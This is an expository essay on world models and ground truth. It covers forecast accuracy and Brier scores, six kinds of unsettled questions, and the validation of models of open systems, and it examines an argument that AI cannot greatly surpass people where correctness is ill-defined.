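# World models without ground truth: limits of accuracy and what they imply for AI capability

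## World models, accuracy and the argument for a human-level cap

A world model is a representation, in a mind, a theory or a machine, that an agent uses to predict what will happen and what its own actions would change. A driver uses one when braking before a bend, and a weather service uses one when issuing a storm warning. For many subjects, anyone can check how good the model is by comparing its predictions with what happens, such as whether the storm arrives. For others, such as how a lawyer should plead a difficult case or what a person owes to strangers, that check is missing or disputed.

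One argument about artificial intelligence (AI) starts from harder subjects like these and concludes that AI systems will never do much better at them than people do. The argument depends on what "accurate" means, how accurate a model can become, and how much an agent's model contributes to its success.

### Three uses of the term

In psychology, a world model is a mental model. Someone walking to the kitchen in the dark uses a mental picture of where the door and the table are to predict what they will reach with their next step. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) cites the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird for this use of the term, and describes people as relying on such representations to set goals beyond what they can currently sense and to plan how to reach them.

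A scientific model serves a similar purpose on paper or in a computer. The standard example is a set of equations for the atmosphere, which meteorologists run forward to forecast the weather. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, uses this example to make the general point that a model captures selected properties that matter for its purpose and need not reproduce every detail. A weather model omits individual leaves and most individual gusts, and forecasters do not consider this a flaw.

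The third use is for a model that an AI system learns from data. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) gives the example of a health assistant deciding whether to recommend a local gym or a health podcast. Its world model predicts how the user's heart rate and sleep would change after each recommendation, and how the conversation would go. The assistant compares the predictions and chooses. Later readings from the user's devices correct the model where it was wrong.

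Even within AI, researchers use the term "world model" loosely. Zhu notes that it is applied to predictive models of dynamics, video generators and learned simulators, and defines it broadly as any learned representation of an environment that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. By that definition, a large language model may also contain a world model. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of text, but the text describes many events, actions and their consequences, so the model may also learn some of how the world works.

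Richens and colleagues define a world model much more narrowly, as an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities whose error stays within a stated bound. A transition probability is the chance that a given action, taken in a given situation, leads to a particular next situation. The definition therefore requires accuracy, and it assumes that there are true probabilities to measure the error against.

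Researchers also disagree about how much of the world the model should cover. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, observes that common descriptions emphasize the physical world, such as objects, laws of motion, and cause and effect. He argues that this is too narrow because the unforeseen consequences of an AI system's actions affect people and institutions as much as objects. A model meant to predict those consequences would have to include the social world and the contents of other minds.

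### Why planning seems to need a model

Planning means comparing possible actions by their likely results, which seems to require a way to predict them. But the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that an agent can behave intelligently by continually sensing and reacting, without any internal representation.

Richens and colleagues answered with a proof that, if an agent can pursue goals made of several steps, an observer can work out the transition probabilities from its choices. Suppose a door opens on 70% of attempts. An experimenter tells the agent that it will try the door 100 times and may aim for either at most *k* openings or more than *k*. A competent agent aims for more than *k* when *k* is 20 and at most *k* when *k* is 90. Its choice switches somewhere near 70, and the switching point reveals the probability that the door opens. An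 agent could not choose well across such goals unless its way of choosing already contained that information.

The recovered model is more accurate when the agent fails less often or can achieve goals with more steps. The same researchers proved that nobody can recover a model in this way from agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action, so the need for a model arises only with longer plans. The original proof covered agents that see their whole environment and never act at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended it to agents that see only part of their environment and choose partly by chance.

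### Ground truth and accuracy

Ground truth is the reference answer used to score a prediction or judgement. Accuracy is how close a model's outputs are to the ground truth, where there is one.

A guide to checking forecasts from the World Meteorological Organization's *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research* defines accuracy as how closely a forecast matches the truth "as represented by observations". Those observations come from instruments such as rain gauges and satellites, and their measurements contain errors too. Forecasters mostly ignore these errors, which is reasonable when they are much smaller than the expected errors in the forecast. So even in a subject with good ground truth, the reference answer is a stand-in that people have reason to trust.

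The simplest measure of accuracy is the share of forecasts that turn out right. The WMO guide gives an invented year of daily rain forecasts in which 304 of 365, or 83%, are correct. But 260 of the days were dry, so a person who forecast "no rain" every day would have scored 71% with no knowledge of meteorology. Forecasters therefore also report skill, which is accuracy measured against a naive reference forecast.

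### Scoring a probability

Many useful predictions are probabilities, which are harder to score. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and the day stays dry, the forecast wasn't necessarily wrong, since it also implied a 30% chance of no rain.

One remedy is to look at many forecasts together. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Real forecasters can be far from well calibrated. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) tabulated 85 rain forecasts and found that when the stated chance was 80% or more, it rained only about half the time.

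Brier's paper also introduced the measure that now carries his name. To compute the Brier score, write the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtract the outcome from the stated probability, square the difference, and average over all the forecasts:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens. If it does not, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Lower is better: zero means complete confidence in what actually occurred, and 1 means complete confidence in the opposite. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 whatever happens. (Brier's own version added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so its figures are twice as large.)

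Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by misstating their beliefs, and squaring the error achieves this. If an event has a 70% chance, given everything the forecaster could know, a forecast of 70% scores 0.09 seven times in ten and 0.49 three times in ten. The average is 0.21, the lowest and therefore best that any forecast can achieve. Forecasting 90% to look decisive averages 0.25, and forecasting 100% averages 0.30.

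The honest forecaster still scores 0.21 on average and cannot improve on that without new information. This is an example of irreducible error, the error that remains even for the best possible predictor with a given body of information.

Calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. Brier worked through ten real rain forecasts, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who had said "30%" every time would have been perfectly calibrated but would not have helped the public tell which occasions were more likely to be wet. On the modern scale, where lower is better, that forecaster scores 0.21. The actual forecasts scored about 0.10 because they gave higher chances of rain to the wet occasions and lower chances to the dry ones.

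### Accuracy and capability

A system's capability is what it can get done, which is different from how accurate its beliefs are. The WMO guide gives the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season. The forecast is almost always right, yet it helps hardly anyone make a better decision. A system that could produce only forecasts of that kind would be extremely accurate and capable of very little. The argument for a human-level cap depends partly on how much accuracy and capability diverge in less trivial cases.

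### The argument

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. In some domains correctness is not well defined.
2. In those domains a world model can be only so accurate.
3. What a system can achieve depends on the accuracy of its world model.
4. People already stand near the limit.

Therefore AI cannot exceed people by much in those domains.

The argument's parts come from writers with different purposes. A 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, which presents AI as a "normal technology" comparable to electricity or the internet, gives a clear example of the first premise. They point out that it is straightforward to test an AI system on sorting legal requests by area of law, because the task has clear correct answers. Preparing a legal filing has no single correct answer, and reasonable people can disagree about the strategy. Other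 questions have no settled answer because, for instance, the outcome lies in the future or the forecast itself will change it.

The second premise is that if accuracy means closeness to a reference answer, then where that answer is blurred or absent, there is a point beyond which calling a model more accurate has no meaning. Richens and colleagues list related but more practical obstacles to accurate models of real systems, including openness, unpredictability and limited data. These would limit a model even where a correct answer exists.

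The third premise is that the limit on how accurate a system's beliefs can be also limits what it can do. Richens and colleagues come close to stating this. They conclude from their proof that the ability of any agent, "natural or artificial", to generalise to new tasks is limited by its ability to learn how the world works. They add that when it isn't feasible to learn the underlying dynamics, nothing guarantees that an agent will succeed at long tasks.

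The first three premises imply a limit on accuracy for people and AI alike, but that limit could be far above human performance. The fourth premise is that people are already close to it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many areas have a high irreducible error, which they attribute to the randomness of the phenomena, and that human performance is "essentially near that limit". They therefore predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. They do not extend the claim to every task, and they accept that machines surpassed people at chess long ago because speed of calculation matters so much in that game.

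The words "by much" make the conclusion somewhat imprecise. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that it is unclear how much allowance to make for minor human failings such as poor calibration. If an AI system beat expert forecasters only because its probabilities were better calibrated, that might or might not count against the conclusion.

### The variant: no teacher but people

Another version of the fourth premise is that machines cannot learn past human level in these domains, because only human judgement can correct them.

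Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a common way to train AI systems. People say which of the system's answers they prefer, and training makes the system more likely to give answers like those. Silver and Sutton argue that relying on such judgements usually leads to "an impenetrable ceiling on the agent's performance", because the rater judges an action before anyone has seen its consequences. If the system finds a strategy whose merits the rater can't recognise, the rater marks it down and the system learns to avoid it.

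Mathematics and programming offer a way round this because a proof checker or software test can judge answers automatically. Researchers call the resulting training signal a verifiable reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics of such training, describes verifiable rewards as powerful where external checking is available, and human feedback as still necessary for subjective or context-dependent tasks. The AI news site The Decoder makes the same distinction in discussing remarks by the researcher Andrej Karpathy. It reports that progress has been greater and easier to measure in code and mathematics than in tasks such as writing or consulting, which lack a clear measure to train against.

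Silver and Sutton want AI systems to learn from the measured effects of their actions, such as exam results or a user's resting heart rate, and expect this to produce superhuman abilities. According to Fortune (2026), Silver has long argued that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, is the only way to build AI that could surpass human knowledge. The variant combines their account of the ceiling with its own claim that in some domains no such measurements exist to replace the human rater.

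Headroom is the gap between the best human performance on a task and the best possible performance. The original fourth premise is that these domains have little headroom, for machines or for anyone else. The variant could be true even if that is false, because it is only that a machine taught solely by people could not exceed the best human performance, however much headroom there may be.

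## Six ways a question can lack a settled answer

The argument's first premise is that correctness is not well defined in some domains. People who say this, or who say that a subject has no ground truth, can mean quite different things. For example, a sealed jar holds a definite number of coins even if nobody knows how many. Nobody can prove that a joke is funny, and it is not obvious that there is a definite fact to prove.

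Writers on machine learning often treat such questions together. *Negative Ontology of True Target for Machine Learning* (2026) groups targets that are "ambiguous, subjective, or even inherently undefinable", and suggests that developers can choose to assume that no true target exists even where one does. *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth* (2025) distinguishes three current uses of "ground truth": the best available check against the outside world, the labels people assigned, and something on which disagreement can be useful for training. It also reports that many researchers would rather drop the term.

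At least six cases need separating:

1. Hidden. The facts already fix one correct answer, but the people asking don't have them. An example is the number of coins in a sealed jar.
2. Open. Nothing that has happened so far fixes the answer, and chance will partly decide it. An example is whether it will rain here a month from today.
3. Forecast-dependent. What people hear about the outcome changes the outcome. An example is whether a bank will suffer a run.
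4. Response-dependent. The correct answer consists in how people do or would respond. An example is whether a joke is funny.
5. Measure-dependent. The question fits several concepts or measures, and these give different answers. An example is whether a country is a democracy.
6. Indeterminate. There is no single correct answer even after someone has chosen the concept and gathered all the facts. Examples are whether a man of 180 cm is tall, and which of two very different careers is better.

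One test that helps to tell them apart uses an imaginary observer who knows every physical fact about the past and present, including everything about people's brains and behaviour, and who can reason without limit. We can ask whether this observer could answer the question, and whether a second observer with the same knowledge would have to give the same answer. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined a similar intelligence, for which "nothing would be uncertain" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*). His claim relied on the assumption that the present fixes the whole future, which is not part of this test.

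| Kind of answer | Could the observer answer? | Would a second observer have to agree? | What accuracy means | Can anyone measure it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | Yes | Yes | Closeness to the existing answer | Yes, if someone can open the jar |
| Open | Only with a probability | Yes, on the probability | Closeness of the stated probability to the real chance | Roughly, over many forecasts with known outcomes |
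| Forecast-dependent | Only given what people will hear | Not if each publishes a forecast | Closeness to what happens after people hear the forecast | Yes, though the forecast helped to cause the result |
| Response-dependent | Yes, given whose responses count | Yes, for the same people and conditions | Closeness to those people's responses | Yes, by asking or watching them |
| Measure-dependent | Yes, given a measure | Only on the same measure | Closeness to the answer on that measure | Yes, separately for each measure |
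| Indeterminate | Disputed | Disputed | Clear in clear cases, disputed elsewhere | In clear cases |

### Unknown answers and absent ones

Some hidden answers will never be found. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Future Contingents* gives the example of whether a mosquito annoyed Caesar as he crossed the Rubicon. A guess about this is still right or wrong, so it has an accuracy, but nobody can measure it.

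Other hidden answers are eventually found. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* mentions murder inquiries that stalled because the suspect had an identical twin, until detectives learned that twins have different fingerprints. The same entry warns against giving up too soon. A snake's tail begins where the rib cage ends, though the question of where it begins sounds unanswerable. Someone who calls a question unanswerable may just not have found the right method.

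People who build datasets can also record a hidden answer as if it were known. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, describe a widely used dataset that labels mushrooms "edible" or "poisonous". Its compilers labelled mushrooms of unknown edibility "poisonous", and no record survives of which ones. A model that matched every label would get a perfect score but still be wrong about any of those mushrooms that are safe to eat.

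On one view, an open answer differs from a hidden one because there is nothing yet to know. Aristotle's example was a sea battle that might happen tomorrow. "There was a sea battle yesterday" is true or false even if the news hasn't arrived. Aristotle held that "there will be a sea battle tomorrow" is neither true nor false, because nothing today makes it so. He still thought it true that there either will or won't be one.

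A modern theory called supervaluationism explains this combination by counting a statement about the future as true if and only if it comes true in every possible future. Some possible futures contain a battle and others don't, so neither "there will be a battle" nor "there won't be a battle" is true yet. "There will or won't be a battle" is already true, because every possible future either contains one or doesn't. *Future Contingents and the Logic of Temporal Omniscience* (Todd and Rabern, 2019) reports that a substantial minority of philosophers since Aristotle have been drawn to the view that statements like the first two are not yet true.

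Forecasters don't need to settle whether a prediction about tomorrow's battle is already true or false, because by tomorrow night they will know the outcome and can compute a Brier score. Until then, if the laws of nature leave the battle partly to chance, even an all-knowing observer can give only a probability, and any other such observer must give the same one. If Laplace was right that the present fixes the future, the question already has an answer that forecasters don't yet know.

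Forecast-dependent answers are different again. Suppose that a bank can repay a fifth of its deposits at short notice. If a trusted forecaster announces that the bank will fail, half of the depositors may ask for their money, and it will fail. If the forecaster announces that it is safe, few will withdraw and it will survive. An observer who kept quiet could work out the result from what depositors were going to hear from others. An observer who had to publish couldn't look up the answer first, because the publication is one of its causes. Two observers in otherwise identical situations could publish opposite forecasts and both be right. (Mathematicians call a forecast that comes true when people act on it a fixed point, and this bank has two.)

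### Answers that depend on people

The philosopher Mark Johnston introduced the term "response-dependent" in 1989. Pettit (2005), in *Response-Dependence Theories*, gives the standard example: something is red if and only if it would look red under normal conditions. It must be possible to describe those conditions independently, for instance as daylight and healthy eyesight, because the definition would be empty if "normal" meant only "whatever makes red things look red".

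A similar statement is true of squares, which look square in good light to people who see well. Yates (2008), in *Response-Dependence*, draws on the philosopher Crispin Wright to explain how being red differs from being square. People's judgements about squares reflect a shape that the object already has, whereas their judgements about red things help to determine what counts as red. Being funny seems more like being red. If a joke has never amused anyone and never would, it is hard to see what could make it funny.

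The answer can also depend on whose responses count. Yates considers what would happen if surgeons swapped everyone's experiences of red and green overnight. If "red" means looking red to whoever is around at the time, grass would be red in the morning. If it means looking red to people as they actually are now, grass would stay green and merely look red. Similarly, a joke about a now-forgotten politician could delight audiences in 1926 and amuse no one today, so a model that predicts laughter can be accurate about one audience and wrong about the other. Once the question names the audience and the occasion, though, all-knowing observers would have to agree on the answer.

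Many people feel that this leaves something out, because two people who argue about taste don't seem to be arguing about an audience. Wright (2021), in *Alethic pluralism, deflationism, and faultless disagreement*, compares two disagreements over dinner. If the diners get different figures for a 12% tip, at least one has made a mistake. If one finds sushi delicious and the other doesn't, the ordinary view is that neither is mistaken. Wright stresses that people who say this mean there is no fact about whether sushi is delicious, not that the fact is unknown and both diners are guessing.

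The idea is hard to make consistent. Suppose Ann thinks sushi is delicious, Ben denies it and neither is mistaken. Ben is mistaken if it is true that sushi is delicious, and Ann is mistaken if it isn't, so one of them is mistaken either way, which contradicts the supposition. One way out is to say that both use "delicious" to mean "delicious to me", but then they don't really disagree. Wright wants to keep both the disagreement and the lack of fault, and suggests that this is possible if truth is a different property in different subjects.

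The choice between these replies affects what a predictive model can be accurate about. If "delicious" means delicious to particular people, the model can be accurate about whether sushi is delicious to them. If Ann and Ben really contradict each other and neither is wrong, there is no single correct verdict on sushi for the model to approximate. Even then, the model could predict very well which of them will order it.

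Whether a country is a democracy depends on people in another way, since someone has to choose what the word requires. A country that holds fair elections but jails critical journalists is a democracy under a measure based only on elections, but not under one that also requires a free press. Two observers who knew every fact about the country would still give opposite answers if they used these different measures.

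The choice of categories can also change how accurate a model appears. Högberg et al. describe a team that trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain, which it did with 74% accuracy. The team then sorted the same pixels into five broader types and trained a new model, which was 92% accurate. Neither set of types is right in general. People choosing a landing site for a rover would have to decide which differences in terrain they need to know about.

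Högberg and colleagues go further and argue that every ground truth is a human construction, even one that rests on direct measurement. One of their examples is a catalogue of fresh craters on Mars, which counted a crater as fresh only if there were images from both before and after it appeared, so it probably missed some fresh craters. They are right that someone always has to choose what to count. But the example relies on a difference between being fresh and being counted as fresh, so whether a crater is fresh is a fact that the definition can get wrong. Such choices matter much more for some questions than for others. Deciding whether to include a foreign token in a count of the coins in a jar may change the total by one, while the choice of a measure of democracy can reverse the answer to a question about it.

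### Borderline cases

Choosing a concept does not always produce an answer, because most concepts are vague. The word "child" can mean either a young person or someone's offspring of any age, and a speaker can remove that ambiguity by saying which they meant. But some people are borderline cases of a young person, and the speaker can't settle those by explaining further. A rule that a child is anyone under 18 would settle them, but only by replacing the ordinary concept with a new one.

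According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many borderline cases are borderline only for a particular method. People may be unable to tell by looking whether a boy is obese, even though scales and a chart could decide it. An absolute borderline case is one that no possible method could decide. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce wrote in 1902 that the uncertainty in such cases exists because "the speaker's habits of language were indeterminate", not because anyone is ignorant of anything.

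An ancient puzzle shows the trouble this causes. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), one grain of wheat does not make a heap. If one grain doesn't, two don't, and if two don't, three don't. Adding a single grain never seems to make the difference, yet enough of these steps lead to the false conclusion that a million grains don't make a heap. Philosophers have three main accounts of what has gone wrong, and each implies a different meaning of accuracy for borderline cases.

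The epistemic account is that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can find. On this view, some exact number of grains is the smallest that makes a heap. Timothy Williamson, a leading defender, holds that usage fixes a word's boundary, but that nobody can know the whole pattern of usage or the rule that leads from it to the boundary. Wright (1995), a critic, sums up the view in *The epistemic conception of vagueness* by saying that speakers who hesitate over a borderline case "do not know any better". Borderline questions would then have hidden answers, like the question about Caesar's mosquito, and nobody could ever tell whether a model was right about them. The account's great attraction is that it leaves ordinary logic unchanged. Even its supporters admit that it is hard to believe, since everyday usage seems far too loose to pick out an exact number.

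Supervaluationists treat vague words the same way they treat the future. They hold that the way people use a vague word is consistent with many boundaries and doesn't settle on one. Suppose the minimum height for a tall man could be anywhere from 175 to 185 cm. Then it is true that a man of 190 cm is tall, because he is tall on every permitted boundary, and false that a man of 170 cm is. It is neither true nor false that a man of 180 cm is tall, and the accurate answer is that he is a borderline case. One odd result is that the sentence "some grain turns a non-heap into a heap" is true, because it holds on every permitted boundary, even though there is no particular grain of which it is true. Another problem is that it seems just as vague which boundaries are permitted.

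Degree theorists say that truth comes in degrees between 0 and 1. *Vagueness*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, has a curve for "tall" that could supply the numbers. The curve treats the minimum height for being tall as variable, with an average of 180 cm and a standard deviation of 5 cm, and gives the probability that a man's height exceeds it. This is 0.5 for a man of 180 cm, about 0.84 for one of 185 cm and about 0.98 for one of 190 cm. If these are degrees of truth, a model that gives 0.8 for the man of 185 cm is nearly right. But someone has to justify the numbers, and critics object that the theory replaces one artificial line with infinitely many. The usual rules also give "he is tall and he is not tall" a value of 0.5 for the man of 180 cm, although it looks like a contradiction.

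A degree of truth of 0.5 differs from a 50% chance because no later event will settle the question as yes or no. The difference affects how a model scores. Suppose researchers require an annotator to label the man of 180 cm either "tall" or "not tall", and the model answers 0.5. Its Brier score is 0.25 whichever label the annotator picks, which looks like irreducible error. If the reference answer is 0.5, the same output scores 0, the best possible score.

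Philosophers have also asked what an omniscient being would say about a borderline case. Paganini (2010), in *God's silence*, imagines a line of women whose heights fall in tiny steps from two metres to one, and an omniscient being who must say of each whether she is tall. Williamson argued that cooperative omniscient beings who used their discretion equally cautiously would all stop saying "yes" at the same woman, which would mean there is a boundary. Hawthorne (2005), in *Vagueness and the mind of God*, sided with the supervaluationists and argued that the "yes" would gradually fade into something else. Paganini rejects both views, arguing that if supervaluationism is correct, there must be women in the line about whom nothing definite is true, not even that they are borderline cases, so an omniscient being would have no cooperative answer.

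Dorr (2005), in *Williamson on Epistemicism*, identifies a weakness in the argument that the observers must agree. If each of them says "yes" exactly when an object is a heap, they all say the same thing. But if the object is a borderline heap, it is indeterminate whether any of them has followed that instruction, so there is no reason to expect them all to react alike, and some might say nothing. In *Vagueness Without Ignorance*, Dorr discusses someone who knows that a glass is between 60% and 70% full and has to tell a questioner whether it is "pretty full". Staying silent need not be a sign of ignorance. This seems a good reply to Williamson, and it means that unless there are hidden boundaries, more knowledge need not bring the observers closer to agreement.

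### Goods that nobody can rank

Comparisons of value can be indeterminate too, or at least seem so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better. If they were equally good, a slight improvement to the legal career, such as a little more pay, would make it better, but it doesn't seem to. On this argument, neither career is better and they aren't equal either.

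Some philosophers reply that there is a ranking but we don't know it, which would make the answer hidden. John Broome and others think "better" is vague, so it can be indeterminate whether one career is better or the two are equal. Derek Parfit believed some comparisons are imprecise in themselves, and that this imprecision is "part of what we would know if we knew the full facts". Ruth Chang argues that two things can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo.

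If Parfit or Chang is right, two all-knowing observers could agree that neither career is better and that the two are not equal. That would be the correct description of the comparison, and a model could get it right. A model that gave every option a single score would get it wrong, because different scores would make one career better, and equal scores would imply that the smallest pay rise in either career would make that career better.

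### One question, several cases

Many real questions belong to several of these cases at once. Suppose a city gives teenagers free bus travel to improve school attendance. A year later attendance has risen from 90% to 91%, and a councillor asks whether the policy succeeded.

The buses' share of the rise is partly hidden, since no record shows what attendance would have been without them. Whether the rise will last is still open, and it may depend on the verdict, because calling the policy a failure in a report could end its funding. If the council also wanted teenagers to feel welcome in the city centre, success consists partly in how they respond. The councillor may judge the policy by attendance and the treasurer by cost per pupil, and they may reach opposite verdicts from the same figures. Even if both judge it only by attendance, a rise of one percentage point may be a borderline case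 of success. There may be no way to rank a small gain for pupils against more crowded buses for pensioners.

A better model could compare the city with similar ones and estimate the effect of the buses much more accurately than the council's staff could, and it could keep improving as long as there was more evidence to use. It could also estimate the probability that the rise will last, though irreducible error would limit the accuracy of that forecast. More data about buses would not settle whether to judge the policy by attendance or by cost, although the model could work out the verdict on each. "No ground truth" is a loose name for all of these conditions, and a limit on accuracy in one need not apply to the others.

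## Can a model of an open system be shown to be accurate?

A city council could estimate the effect of free buses by building a model of school attendance, and would then have to decide whether to trust it. Regulators face the same problem with models of groundwater, climate and buried nuclear waste. By the early 1990s, scientists often described such models as "verified" or "validated". Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, argued that nobody can verify a model of a natural system, because natural systems are never closed. A system is closed if everything that bears on the result is specified and known to be correct. In an open system, something outside the model can always make a difference. (This is a different sense of "open" from an open answer, which depends on chance.)

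### Verification, validation and confirmation

Verifying a statement means establishing that it is true. Oreskes and colleagues give the example of someone who says, "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." It rains, but a friend finds the house empty, so the statement looks false. The friend then learns that the speaker's mother has died. The speaker had meant what they said but had left out a condition. People can rule out such omissions in mathematics and logic, where they fix the meaning of every symbol, but not in nature.

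Programmers can check the mathematics in a groundwater model, but the model also needs numbers that describe the ground, such as how easily water passes through it. Geologists measure this at a few boreholes, while the model uses values for blocks that may be kilometres across. Measuring every block would mean digging up the region. The measurements also rely on assumptions about the instruments and the rock.

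If the model's output disagrees with observations, it may be impossible to tell whether the fault lies in the main theory or in one of these added assumptions. If the output agrees, the model may still be wrong, because a wrong model can produce the right output. For example, if the friend finds the speaker at home working on the paper, it doesn't follow that it is raining, since the speaker may have stayed in on a sunny day. Agreement can only confirm a model, which means making it more probable that the ideas behind it are sound. More observations, and more varied ones, confirm it more strongly but never completely.

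Oreskes and colleagues accept a weak sense of "validate", in which a computer program is valid if it is internally consistent and has no detectable flaws. They reject the stronger sense used by the US Department of Energy, in which a validated model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world". In a note, they allow that a model of a particular site might represent it accurately, although there would be no way to demonstrate this.

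So their argument limits what people can prove about a model, but not how accurate the model can be. The argument also can't explain why social or moral subjects would be harder than physics, because they apply it to every scientific hypothesis.

According to Oreskes and colleagues, modellers commonly adjust a model until it reproduces the first part of a historical record, then test it on the second part. The model usually performs poorly, so they adjust it again, and the second part is no longer an independent test. Oreskes and colleagues also cite a review of five studies that checked the forecasts of groundwater models years later and found that none was accurate. Some models were based on records too short to show the range of natural conditions. In other cases, the modellers had misunderstood the system or the system had changed.

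### Two models that fit the same data

More than one model can fit the same observations, which philosophers call underdetermination. A simple groundwater example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that wells around a village show the water table falling by 1 metre every 100 metres, a slope of 1%. In a standard simple model, the slope depends on how much water flows through the ground and how easily the ground lets it through, which is called the conductivity:

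slope = flow ÷ conductivity

Two modellers choose different values:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly flow through each square metre | 10 cubic metres | 20 cubic metres |
| Conductivity | 1,000 metres a year | 2,000 metres a year |
| Predicted slope | 1% | 1% |
| Speed of the water | 50 metres a year | 100 metres a year |
| Time to travel 1 kilometre | 20 years | 10 years |

(The water moves only through gaps that make up a fifth of the ground, so its speed is five times the flow per square metre.)

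Both models match every well exactly. But if fuel leaks into the ground a kilometre uphill from the village's drinking water, model A predicts that it will arrive in 20 years and model B predicts 10. If model A is right, model B has too much water and ground that is too permeable, and these two errors cancel out when it predicts the slope of the water table. Timing how fast dye moves through the ground would reveal the errors, but adding more wells of the same kind would not.

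Oreskes and colleagues say that the available data always fit more than one model, and that scientists then have to choose by simplicity, elegance or personal preference. This is true in principle, but it matters little in practice if the competing models agree about everything anyone needs to know, or if someone can collect the data that would separate them. In social subjects, those data may be impossible to collect. A rise in school attendance might be explained by free buses in one model and by a mild winter in another, and nobody can rerun the year without the buses.

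### Models that are false on purpose

There is a further problem with asking whether evidence confirms a model. Parker (2020) points out in *Model Evaluation*, when discussing the 1994 paper, that scientists usually know from the start that the model is false. They have idealised it, deliberately simplifying or distorting some features of the real system.

Weisberg's *Validating Idealized Models* describes two models of the beech forests that once covered much of central Europe. Ecologists wanted to know why these forests contained patches of different species and ages. The simpler model is a grid of squares that each pass from open ground to birch, then mixed forest, then mature beech. The other important rule is that when an old beech falls, the beech to its north loses its shade and becomes more likely to die. The grid started in a random arrangement and had become patchy after 170 steps.

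The model unrealistically treats the forest as a grid, with no wind or tree heights. Because it contains so little, ecologists could see that the growth cycle and the loss of shade were enough to produce patches. A model containing everything known about beeches might have produced the same patches without showing which causes mattered. A second model, BEFORE, added four layers of height and occasional storms. In BEFORE, storm damage made neighbouring patches develop in step, an effect the first model could not produce.

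When modellers idealise a system, one of their simplifications may produce the result by itself. They can check for this by changing the simplifications and seeing whether the result still holds.

Weisberg suggests replacing the question of whether a model is true with the question of how similar it is to its target for a given purpose. His measure is roughly this:

similarity = weight of the shared features ÷ weight of the shared and unshared features together

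A model's overall accuracy depends on how its features are weighted, even when every fact about the target is settled. Suppose three features of a forest matter: its patches, its growth cycle and its vertical layers. The simpler beech model includes only the first two, so it scores 2/3 if all three count equally. An ecologist who only wants to explain the patches might give the layers no weight, and the score would be 1. Someone studying how much light reaches seedlings might count the layers double, and the score would be 1/2.

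### Adequate for what, and for whom

Parker proposes instead that we judge a model by its adequacy for a purpose. On her main definition, a model is adequate for a purpose in a certain kind of use if people who use it that way are very likely to achieve the purpose. For example, forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center might want to predict whether the sea will rise above a dangerous level at certain places in the next 48 hours. A model is adequate for this if they would almost always predict correctly when using it with their usual method in their usual circumstances.

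A model has to suit its target, user, method and circumstances together. A physical model for teaching can fail because classroom vibrations disturb it. Equations can be very accurate and still explain nothing to people who find them too complicated. A simplification in a forecasting model may amplify errors common in the starting data, though the same model might work well with data collected another way.

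The best model for one user may therefore not be the best for another. Some simplifications exist only because people have limited patience and memory, so a machine might do better with a model that no person could use.

Parker answers four objections. One is that the standard is too demanding, since it is often unclear whether a model is adequate. The philosopher Joel Katzav proposed that climate scientists should instead judge their models by whether the results are real possibilities. Parker replies that revealing possibilities is also a purpose, and an easier one to assess than precise prediction. Another objection is that scientists sometimes just want an accurate representation, and she replies that this can be a purpose too.

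Another objection is that Parker blames a good model for its users' failings. She replies that the model is inadequate only for that use, and that the remedy may be to improve the method. The last objection is that accurate representation is what really matters, and will be all that matters once computers are fast enough. Parker agrees that faithful models are often desirable, but says that human limitations will persist and that scientists have to work with the tools they have today. Her reply seems right about today's science, but it doesn't settle how much a user with far fewer limitations would gain from a more faithful model.

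Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright (2017), in *What's so special about empirical adequacy?*, go further and question why an acceptable theory must get the facts right. They endorse two other purposes for theories, helping people to understand the world and to manage it. But managing the world usually requires some facts. An engineer comparing flood defences needs to know which would hold back more water, though they may not need the exact height of next century's floods.

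The 1994 paper contains a different objection, which is harder to answer. Engineers working on nuclear waste had proposed that a model need only be adequate for showing compliance with federal regulations. Oreskes and colleagues replied that this assumes the regulations are adequate. Modellers can test whether a model serves a given purpose, but someone still has to choose that purpose.

The approach also assumes that whoever evaluates a model knows what it is for. *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose* (Bokulich and Parker, 2021) extended the approach to data, which scientists process and correct before using. *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling* (Wallis, 2026) uses an example from research on microbes to argue that adequacy for purpose can stop being a good test when different people produce and use the data. This could happen with the mushroom dataset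 described earlier. Counting doubtful mushrooms as poisonous is sensible for someone deciding what to eat, but a later researcher who wanted to know what share of mushrooms are poisonous would get the wrong answer and could not correct it.

### Do predictive models learn the structure behind their data?

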